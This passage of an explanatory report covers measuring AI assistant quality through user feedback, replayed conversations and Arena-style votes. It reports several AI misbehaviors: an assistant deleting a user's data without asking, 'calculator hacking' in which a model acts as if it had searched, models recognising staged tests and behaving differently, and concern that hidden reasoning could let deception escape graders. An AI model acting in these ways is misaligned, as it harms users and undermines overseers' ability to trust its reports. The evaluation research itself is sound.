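In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message. A failure in these conversations would almost always count as invisible, even if the user was dissatisfied, because the user sent no later message that could contain a complaint. In conversations with several turns, 50% of failures were invisible.

One-message conversations accounted for about 36,000 of the 49,000 invisible failures, if every failure in them was counted as invisible. Some of these users probably believed a false answer. Others may have seen at once that the answer was useless and closed the page. The label "invisible" covers both because it depends only on what is in the log. For people who kept talking, 50% is the better estimate, so a team looking only for complaints would still miss half of the failed conversations.

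The 63% failure rate is even less certain. Tchuindjo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, check conversations from 2025, and it flagged errors in only 2.9% of them. Assistants had improved by then, but the two studies also counted different things. Tchuindjo and colleagues looked for faults in the assistant's behavior, while Potts and Sudhof included any conversation that seemed to end with the user's goal unmet. A small model that reads each conversation once may also miss many errors.

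### Newer models and the same requests

WildChat's original answers come from models that are now very old, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1) and two from Anthropic (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6), answer the requests from 2,000 one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%.

The vast majority of the remaining failures were again invisible, and Potts and Sudhof conclude that the pattern persists in newer models. Their experiment cannot show this, because no user read the new answers and each conversation ended after one request, so nobody could complain. To learn whether people now notice more failures or fewer, researchers would need recent conversations of several turns.

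The drop in failures is better supported, since the requests and the labeling method stayed the same. Sonnet 4.6 never went off topic, which the older models did in 74 of the 2,000 answers. It answered without asking for needed clarification in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5%, but gave more than the user asked for in 27.9%, up from 17.2%. The size of the drop is uncertain because Opus 4.6 graded its own answers and those of similarly capable models, and it may have overlooked mistakes it would make itself.

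The starting figure of 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the results for the full 100,000 conversations, which imply that at least 57% of those with one message failed. Chance cannot explain so large a gap in a sample of 2,000. The failure rate seems to depend on how the researchers drew or labeled each batch.

### What people complain about when asked

Complaints give a different picture of what goes wrong. In *Putting HUMANS first*, a study of voice assistants by Gan, Held and Yang (2026), 776 people in the United States each talked to one of seven models for up to ten minutes and then rated it. Of the 741 who left comments explaining their ratings, 621 expressed some dissatisfaction. GPT-5.2 summarized each complaint, proposed 25 categories from the summaries, and assigned every complaint to one or more of them.

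| Complaint | Share of the 621 |
|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speech | 42.8% |
| Failure to carry out the task | 23.7% |
| Slow response | 23.0% |
| Stilted conversation | 18.8% |
| Answers too long | 17.2% |
| Misunderstood what the user wanted | 13.2% |
| Failed to recognize the words | 8.7% |
| Wrong or unreliable information | 4.7% |

At least one of three faults of conversational style (robotic speech, stilted conversation and long answers) appeared in 56.7% of complaints. The percentages for each fault add up to 79% because many people mentioned more than one. A team that lets a complaint belong to several categories should count the people affected separately from the category totals.

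Wrong information was near the bottom of the list, although confidence traps were among the three most common invisible failures in WildChat. The tasks differed, since many of the voice conversations were errands such as booking a simulated flight. Complaint counts also favor faults that users can perceive, because people hear a robotic voice immediately but may never learn that a fact was wrong.

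The study does not show how often people are dissatisfied with voice assistants. The rating page told participants to be critical and to reserve the top score for truly outstanding experiences, and they could earn a small bonus for detailed comments.

### Grouping failures in private logs

A company with millions of conversations can have models read them and sort the failures into themes. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. A model looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then checked whether anything the assistant did wrong might explain the change. It wrote a diagnosis with quotations as evidence, and models grouped the diagnoses by theme.

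In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but it was unclear whether they meant a few cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking or making a backup, and the user reported that all their data was gone. A reviewer reading only the request and the code could easily have missed the problem. In another case, the assistant ended eight messages in a row by asking whether it should continue, a harmless question that becomes annoying when repeated.

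Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. If 2% of the other conversations contained a violation, about 4% of those with worsening mood would, so most of the conversations that the first step selects would contain none. The method also selects conversations by the user's mood, so it would miss the taxpayer's conversation, because the taxpayer left content.

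To check the method, Sheahan compared its findings with what people were already saying about the models. Without a list of faults to look for, the judges found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions. These findings agreed with public comments and OpenAI's own tests. This is good evidence that the method detects widespread differences, but weaker evidence that it detects rare, previously unknown faults. Stronger judges also did better on a set of conversations that experts had labeled, mainly because they found more of the real failures.

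Grouping also protects privacy to some extent, since staff can read a summary of a theme before deciding whether they need to open any conversation. A theme that covers only two or three people could still identify someone, so a team should set a minimum size for the groups it shows.

### From a failure to a test

A team has to find the cause of a failure before fixing it, and similar failures can have different causes. A wrong tax date may come from old training data, a search that was turned off, or a search that returned last year's page. The team can tell which from the log if it includes the search results. Sheahan describes a user who asked about an earthquake they had just felt and got details of a different one. The assistant had relied on outdated sources and then insisted on its answer when the user objected, and these two faults need separate fixes.

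To make a test from the Excel case, a team can save the conversation up to and including the user's request and write down what a good response must do, such as ask which cells to delete. The team then runs each new version of the model on the saved conversation several times, because a model can pass once by luck.

Luck can also make an unchanged model look better. Suppose a model fails 30% of the time on each of 1,000 requests, and the team saves the 300 where it happened to fail. If the same model tries those 300 again, it will fail on only about 90. A new version that fails on 90 is therefore no better than the old one, but the team can only see this if it reruns the old version too.

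Tests built from past failures are also a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set consists of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) examines 13 cases in which a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13, about as many as guessing would. Such tests are still useful for showing whether an old failure has returned.

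### Replaying real conversations before release

Williams and colleagues got better forecasts by replaying ordinary conversations. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model to test the forecasts.

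The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases above. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the real rates. The replays came closer to the real rates than Challenging Prompts did in 6 of the 9 categories that allowed a comparison.

Overall, the replays did no better than a simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The replays came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average error was no lower. But they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company can't know in advance which categories will change that much, which is a good reason to run the replays anyway.

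The largest error was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay setup and the live product. After GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, they found that a replay would have exposed it before the model's release.

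Replays have several other limits:

- The replay stops after one answer, so it does not show whether the user would have been satisfied, complained or left.
- The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, where other faults may occur.
- A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among a million replays.
- An assistant that edits files or sends messages cannot safely repeat those actions on live systems.

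For the last problem, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Outsiders can try the same method with WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of its conversations and compared the results with OpenAI's private figures. For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. Estimates this accurate can separate common faults from rare ones but can't detect a modest improvement. Errors were about 37 times larger for faults connected with tools and longer tasks, both of which are rare in WildChat.

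### Models that suspect a test

A model is also less likely to think it is being tested in a replay than in a staged test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and say whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified 99% to 100% of the staged tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.1% of replays as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mistook for tests.

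A model's written reasoning can also mention, unprompted, that it is being evaluated. GPT-5.2's did so in 26.8% of cases in a set of staged tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, staged tests will not accurately show how it behaves with users.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models may therefore have done badly partly because they guessed wrongly what the testers wanted. Replays give them less reason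 to guess, because the requests come from people who wanted help.

Graders of replays still have to recognize misbehavior, and for faults such as deception, Williams and colleagues' graders read the model's reasoning. This may become harder, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If a model's reasoning no longer reveals its intentions, it could deceive users in a replay without the grader noticing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists replays alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior.

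## Votes between two anonymous answers

A log shows how a user reacted to one answer, but not whether she would have preferred another model's. Some websites collect that comparison by asking users to vote between two answers without naming the models. The best-known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which uses the votes to publicly rank the models.

### From a request to a vote

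The research group LMSYS and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Arena as a university project in May 2023. About a year later, LMSYS (2024) counted over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models. By June 2026, users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

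A vote takes four steps:

1. The user types any request she likes.
2. The site picks two models at random and shows their answers without names.
3. She votes for one answer or declares a tie.
4. The site reveals the names and adds her vote to the ranking.

Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. If an answer reveals which model wrote it, Arena discards the vote.

A strict user and a lenient one may give the same answer different thumbs or star ratings, but they can still agree on which of two answers is better.

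### From votes to scores

Arena could simply rank models by the share of votes they win, but a model that happened to face weak opponents would then look strong. It uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a formula from 1952 that also underlies some sports rankings. Each model has a single score, and the chance that it wins a vote depends only on how far its score is from its opponent's:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

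If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning a vote. If A is 100 points ahead, its chance is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A lead of 200 points raises it to about 76%.

A computer calculates the scores that make the actual votes most likely, which allows comparisons between models that were never paired in a vote. If X beats Y in 64% of votes, and Y beats Z in 64%, then X is 200 points ahead of Z and should beat it 76% of the time. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Only the differences between scores have meaning, so Arena fixed one older model at 1,114 points and scored the others relative to it, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

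The scores are estimates, and their accuracy depends on the number of votes. Suppose a model wins about half of 2,500 votes. The standard error of its win rate is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,500, or one percentage point. Between nearly equal models, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 points of score, so the usual 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. A model that leads another by 5 points may therefore well be the worse of the two. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many votes.

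A single score also hides differences between tasks. Suppose A beats B in 70% of votes on coding and 40% of votes on writing. If half of the votes are on coding and half on writing, A wins 55% overall and ranks above B. If only a fifth are on coding and the rest are on writing, A wins 46% and ranks below B, although neither model has changed.

The mix of requests on Arena changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena has retired keeps a score based on the older mix. By spring 2025, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes. When the researchers simulated four models and retired one halfway through a change in the mix, the final ranking differed from the ranking when all four stayed in.

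### What a vote leaves out

A vote records which of two answers one person preferred for one request, not how good either answer was. If both answers give the taxpayer the wrong date, one of them still wins her vote. If the dates differ, she knows that at least one is wrong, which she would not have learned from a single answer. But she may not know which, and may vote for the clearer or friendlier answer.

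A vote also does not record how much better the winner was, so a model that is slightly better on 60% of requests and far worse on the other 40% will beat its rival. Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, which would at least separate near-ties from clear preferences.

People who visit a site to compare models may also ask for different things than people who need an answer. Singh and colleagues report that Arena's users lean toward developers and that their requests include many puzzles and math problems. In one published set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none were about Chaucer. At the time of the study, Arena also limited requests to 12,000 characters, which excluded questions about long documents.

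Surge AI, which sells human data for training and evaluating models and so competes with Arena, has made the harshest criticism of the votes. Its staff checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters chose an answer that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. If every vote was a straight choice between two answers, random votes would have produced about 50% disagreement, so the figure implies that the votes contained almost no information about quality. That would be surprising for votes in general, and the figure depends on the judgment of a competitor's staff. The examples are better evidence that voters who don't check facts can reward an invented one.

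### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters often favor answers that are long or full of headings, lists and bold type. Arena's default ranking therefore includes a correction called style control, which adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. Fitting this formula to all the votes gives an estimate of how much these features help an answer win and how much of a model's success remains once their effect is removed.

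Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a lead of about 70 points, and A's answers are usually much longer. Votes among all the models suggest that an answer that much longer would win 56% of the time against one of equal quality, which is worth about 42 points. Subtracting those 42 points to correct for length leaves A with a lead of about 28 points, or an expected win rate of 54%. The corrected score estimates how A would do if its answers were as long as B's.

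This works only for features that a program can measure. Flattery, a confident tone and a charming joke may also win votes, but counting words or headings does not capture them. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed more errors when a model sounded authoritative. Two answers with the same length and layout can still differ in how authoritative they sound.

The correction can also remove credit for content that voters were right to value. A long answer may win because it includes a warning that the short one left out. If better models tend to write longer answers because they have more to say, the calculation may attribute part of their quality to length. The estimated effect of length is also an average over many requests, but extra length may help in an explanation of a disease and annoy someone who asked for the date of an event. The corrected and uncorrected rankings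 are therefore more useful together, since much of a model's success probably came from presentation if it drops many places after the correction.

A long or well-formatted answer is not necessarily accurate, so in July 2026 Arena introduced a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by preference. This could lower the score of a model that wins votes with confident mistakes, if the accuracy check finds errors that voters missed.

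### The French government's arena

France's ministry of culture and the government's digital affairs directorate opened a similar site, compar:IA, in October 2024, mainly to collect French requests and preferences that anyone can use to train or study models. Companies keep most such data private, and only about 1.5% of the conversations in the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection are in French. The site is also meant to teach people that AI models differ and use energy.

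*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 600,000 requests, 250,000 votes and 300,000 visitors by February 7, 2026. About 89% of the requests were in French. Users could encounter 104 models, 29 of them proprietary.

The steps are almost the same as on Arena. Users can also react to individual messages, and they see an estimate of the electricity each model used only after voting, so it cannot influence that vote. Since November 2025 the site has published a Bradley–Terry ranking, updated weekly. Its makers describe the ranking as exploratory and educational rather than a formal benchmark.

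Termignon and colleagues list several reasons for that caution:

- The users are volunteers, many of them already interested in AI or sent to the site by schools, and the site does not record who they are.
- People avoid confidential and work-related requests because the site may publish what they type.
- Some users may vote without reading both answers.
- Longer, more confident or more conversational answers may win even when their information is no better.
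- Faster answers may seem more fluent or reliable.

The effect of speed is especially hard to interpret because users have good reason to prefer a faster model, but a model's speed depends partly on the computers that run it. The same model could win more votes on a faster server. Termignon and colleagues name speed as a possible bias but don't measure its effect. A team could measure it by randomly delaying some answers and comparing how often delayed and undelayed answers win.

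The model that users judge may also differ from the one its developer intended. Proprietary models usually came with the developer's standing instructions, while the open models on compar:IA at first had none. Some companies that run open models for the site may use compressed versions without disclosing it, and these are cheaper but can be less accurate. Either difference could make an open model lose votes for reasons unrelated to its design.

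### Publishing the best of many versions

Companies can put unreleased models on Arena under codenames. Arena presents this as a way for the public to influence which models go forward. The practice also lets a company test many versions and release the one with the highest score.

The practice became controversial in April 2025, when critics noticed that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Arena was not the one people could download. Arena wrote in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the downloadable version and announced changes to its rules.

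Later that month, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an investigation of private testing that also appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had collected about 5,800 comparisons from Arena between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who their developers were. On the main ranking, 27 private models identified themselves as Meta's, 10 as Google's and 7 as Amazon's. Sixteen more Meta models appeared only on the ranking for images.

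These counts are approximate, because a model's answer about who made it is sometimes wrong. They also cover the period just before Meta's release, when Meta had the most reason to test. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after seeing what they thought was unfair treatment of a Cohere model.

Private testing can raise a score even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and each gets 2,500 votes. The copies' measured scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of 7 points, and the highest will be about 1,211 on average. If the company publishes only that score, its model will appear about 11 points better than it is.

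The best score rises further if the versions' true scores differ. The last column of the table shows this case, where their standard deviation is 20 points. The table assumes 2,500 votes for each version.

| Versions tested | Average gain of the best score, identical versions | Average gain, versions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 11 | 33 |
| 27 | 14 | 42 |
| 50 | 16 | 48 |

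Singh and colleagues give two figures for their simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text and appendix. By the calculation behind the table, the larger gain would require true scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, a wide spread for versions of one model, while the smaller would require about 26. The smaller figure is more plausible, but it still depends on an assumption about how much the versions differ.

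The researchers also tried it on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, so the gap between the identical copies could be due to chance. But a company free to publish either score would choose the higher one.

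### Arena's reply and the rules since

Arena replied that private testing has little effect. It estimated that the best of 50 identical models would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes each, and that this advantage would disappear as new users voted. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates the gain in the same case at about 18 points, using a formula that somewhat overstates it. The two sides' estimates of how much luck contributes are therefore close.

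Arena and Singh's group disagree more about model versions that really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues answer that a company able to test many versions can overtake a rival that submits only one, even if the rival's models are better on average.

The table supports part of each argument. When a company tests 27 versions that differ, the highest-scoring one gains 42 points on average. About 38 of those points are a real advantage with Arena's voters and the rest are luck, so the score is a fairly accurate guide to how that version will do on Arena. But a rival that tests only one version will usually end up well behind, even if its models are just as good on average. A lead of 42 points means winning 56% of votes. The ranking is therefore a misleading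 measure of the two companies' skill, because one company had 27 chances to find a version that these voters like.

Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI had received 20.4%. Users often repeat one another's requests, and 7.3% of those made in December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. A company that has seen one month's requests therefore has some idea of what users will ask its model the following month.

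To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained a model on three mixtures of examples. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with another model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

Arena fairly objected that a language model had judged the ArenaHard comparisons, so the result does not show how much a model would gain in human votes. MMLU is also a weak check on whether the training helped elsewhere, because a model can learn to write better answers without scoring higher on multiple-choice questions. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena's requests helps most with similar requests.

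Arena denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as Arena's system could handle, that it had published rules for such tests in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, to mark retired models, and to label some scores "provisional." If more than ten models had been in testing at the same time, a model's score would keep that label until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

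New votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck. If the best of ten identical copies starts 11 points too high after 2,500 votes and then receives 7,500 more, its combined score will be about 3 points too high. Counting only the votes cast after the release would remove the error.

To address the problem that Llama 4 exposed, Arena's policy of April 30, 2026 requires a developer to confirm in writing that the version it tested is identical to the one it will release. The score is preliminary at first. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two versions differ, or if the public cannot use the model within two weeks of the score's publication. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires developers to keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

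These rules make it harder to earn a score with one model and release another, but they don't reveal how many versions a company tried. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every version it tested and to limit how many each company could test at once, perhaps to three. In its reply, Arena defended its practice of publishing results only for models the public can use.

### When two votes decide first place

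In August 2025, Huang and colleagues showed that removing a small number of votes can change which model ranks first. Trying every combination to find the smallest set that would do this would have taken too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking.

In an older public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing just two moved the runner-up into first place. The leader and the runner-up were different versions of GPT-4. In the two removed votes, the runner-up had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

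A surprising loss lowers a model's score more than an expected one. A model that is 300 points ahead should win 85% of the time, so a loss lowers its score about 1.7 times as much as a loss to an equal opponent. But one vote has little effect. If the runner-up had 5,000 votes, removing two such losses would raise its score by only about a quarter of a point, while its standard error would be about 5 points. The two versions of GPT-4 were too close to tell from the data which was better.

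Other rankings needed more removals, but seldom many.

| Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, expert annotators | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

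Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was more stable because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also covered only six models, and a ranking is more stable when the leader is well ahead. The basketball result makes it harder to blame instability on careless voters, because game results don't depend on votes.

The test deliberately removes the votes whose loss would change the ranking most, so it doesn't show that losing two random votes would change the leader. A model 200 points ahead would stay ahead, so the whole ranking isn't arbitrary. But the result is a good reason to treat models with overlapping margins of error as tied, even if a company's announcement ranks one of them first.

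Careless votes shrink the measured gaps between models, which makes close models harder to tell apart. If a tenth of voters choose at random, a model that should win 64% of votes will win only 62.6%, and a true gap of 100 rating points will shrink to about 90.

### Coordinated voting and the defenses against it

People who want a particular model to win can vote for it whatever it writes. Hiding the models' names makes this harder but not impossible, because models have recognizable habits. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed in simulations based on past votes that coordinated voting could move models up or down the ranking if the site lacked adequate defenses. The researchers reported the weakness to Arena, which said at the time that it knew of no actual attempt to manipulate the ranking this way.

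Arena already had bot protection, limits on how often one source could vote, and a system for detecting suspicious voters. It began working with the researchers to add logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. These measures make an attack more expensive, but still possible.

Some defenses against manipulation, such as requiring an account, also discourage honest voters. compar:IA requires no account because its makers want people without technical knowledge to take part, but this gives it less information for recognizing repeat voters. Detection by voting pattern can also flag honest people with unusual tastes, much as the filters tested on BlenderBot's feedback could misclassify honest users as trolls.

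### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

In September 2025, Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed results from its users' votes. Constantin reported that by June 2026 the service was bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year. The investment research company Sacra says customers pay based on how much they use the service, including for evaluation campaigns.

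Critics see a conflict of interest because some of the companies that pay Arena also compete in its public ranking. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models and argues that even the appearance of favoritism could damage trust in the ranking. TechCrunch raised the objection in the headline *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena's founders respond by claiming "structural neutrality."

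AI developers fund Arena more as customers than as shareholders. When Arena announced $150 million of new investment, it named venture capital firms and the University of California's investment office, but no AI developer. It has also published its method for turning votes into scores, so outsiders can check the calculation when they have the votes.

None of this criticism includes evidence that a company has bought a higher score. But Arena earns more when customers run more tests, which gives it a financial reason to resist a strict limit on private versions. Publishing the number of versions each company tested would let readers judge how much selection contributed to its score.

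### Agent Mode and finished tasks

Voting on two answers works less well for long tasks, such as building a website or analyzing a set of files. The user would have to inspect two long pieces of work, and each might depend on corrections she made along the way. Arena has introduced Agent Mode for such tasks. *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode* presents it as a way to measure how useful models are for multi-step work.

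Its ranking depends on how sessions turn out rather than on pairwise votes. Arena randomly varies the parts of the system, including the main model, so, as in an A/B test, differences in the results are unlikely to come from one model getting easier tasks. According to Arena's help page, the index combines four measures.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Task completion | How often users confirm that the task is done |
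| Praise versus complaint | Whether users praise the work or complain about it |
| Steerability | How often a correction from the user leads to a satisfactory fix |
| Bash reliability | How often the model avoids causing errors in the commands it runs on a computer |

The command errors come from the computer, so this measure does not depend on what the user noticed or liked. It does not show whether the model built the right thing, since a model can run every command correctly and still build the wrong one.

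Task completion is closer to what people want from an agent than a preference between two texts, but measuring it relies on users to confirm that the task was done. A user can try a game before confirming that it works, but may confirm a tax form without noticing that it gives the wrong deadline. The data is also missing for users who leave without confirming anything.

Using praise and complaints as measures requires interpreting follow-up messages, which is difficult. Steerability covers only sessions in which the user made a correction. Suppose one model needs correcting only on hard requests, while another also fails on easy ones but fixes those failures quickly. The second model could score better on steerability even though it creates more work for its users.

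The combined index depends on the weight given to each measure. If one model completes more tasks and another makes fewer command errors, changing the weights could reverse their order. A company choosing a model for unsupervised work may care most about the errors, while someone who plans to check every step may care more about how well the model responds to corrections. Both would learn more from the four separate scores than from the index.

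## Who gives feedback, and how silence distorts the numbers

Most people who use an assistant never rate an answer, complain about one or vote, so the feedback a team receives may suffer from selection bias. The bias can arise because a product's users differ from the people the team wants to know about, because some users respond more readily than others, or because users react to some answers and ignore the rest.

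### How a new layout can raise the score

Suppose 10,000 people each get one answer, and 85% of them are satisfied. Satisfied users press a rating button 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4% of the time, so 59% of the ratings are positive. The company then introduces a layout that doubles the number of ratings from satisfied users.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up share |
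|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old layout | 8,500 | 1,500 | 85 | 60 | 59% |
| New layout, same model | 8,500 | 1,500 | 170 | 60 | 74% |
| New layout, worse model | 8,000 | 2,000 | 160 | 80 | 67% |

The share rises to 74% with no change in the model. Even if the model gets worse and 500 more people are dissatisfied, the share is still higher than under the old layout.

The size of the distortion depends on how the two response rates compare:

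thumbs-up / thumbs-down = (satisfied users / dissatisfied users) × (response rate of the satisfied / response rate of the dissatisfied)

Under the old layout, this is 5.67 × 0.25 = 1.42. If the new layout had doubled both response rates, the share would have stayed at 59%. A team can therefore compare the shares from two months or two products only if the ratio between the response rates is the same in both. Two products with different buttons and forms are unlikely to have the same ratio.

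The ratings alone cannot show whether the condition holds. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) points out that a team knows two quantities, the numbers of positive and negative ratings, but not three others: the share of satisfied users and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The 85 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down would also fit a product that satisfied only half its users, if 1.7% of the satisfied and 1.2% of the dissatisfied responded.

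### Who uses the product

A ranking of models can depend on who rates them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 models in late 2023. Each person wrote an opening message and rated up to four models' answers on a sliding scale. The researchers had also surveyed the participants about their backgrounds, so they could rank the models separately for each group. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the United States, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa.

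Some of these shifts may be due to chance. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, the results were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly.

The ranking also changed with the topic. Participants who could discuss anything often asked about cooking, travel or popular culture, while those asked to raise something controversial often chose abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not when participants could discuss anything, and Claude 2 did the reverse. People testing an assistant may therefore favor a different model from people who want help with cooking. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than in Arena's votes, possibly because Arena's users ask more about coding and other tasks.

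An average can hide a group that is badly served. In simulations with the American participants, Kirk and colleagues had groups of 100 people choose one model for everybody. An all-white group seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative group did, but its choices were worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model, shown with three others, would be an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time.

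PRISM's participants were English speakers recruited online who were disproportionately white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset of preferences from several countries, criticizes PRISM for being heavily skewed toward Western countries.

People's preferences among models seem to vary more with age than with politics or ethnicity. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits research participants and so benefits if companies worry about their samples. The results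 also show some stability, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall.

An assistant's answer can also depend on who is asking. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) used Chilean names to vary the user's name in otherwise identical requests. The wording, tone and content of three models' answers changed systematically, most consistently on questions about employment. If a group is missing from the feedback, a team may not learn what its members prefer or whether the assistant treats them differently.

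Even a representative sample can't show how people's preferences differ if the answers they choose between are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as individual freedom or respect for tradition, and their choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four separate answers to a request, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values.

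That share rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four answers at once that represented diverse values. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. The percentages are approximate because a model judged which values each answer expressed. The same problem could affect any pairwise vote. If both answers are secular, a religious user can't show by voting that she wanted something else.

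### Which users respond

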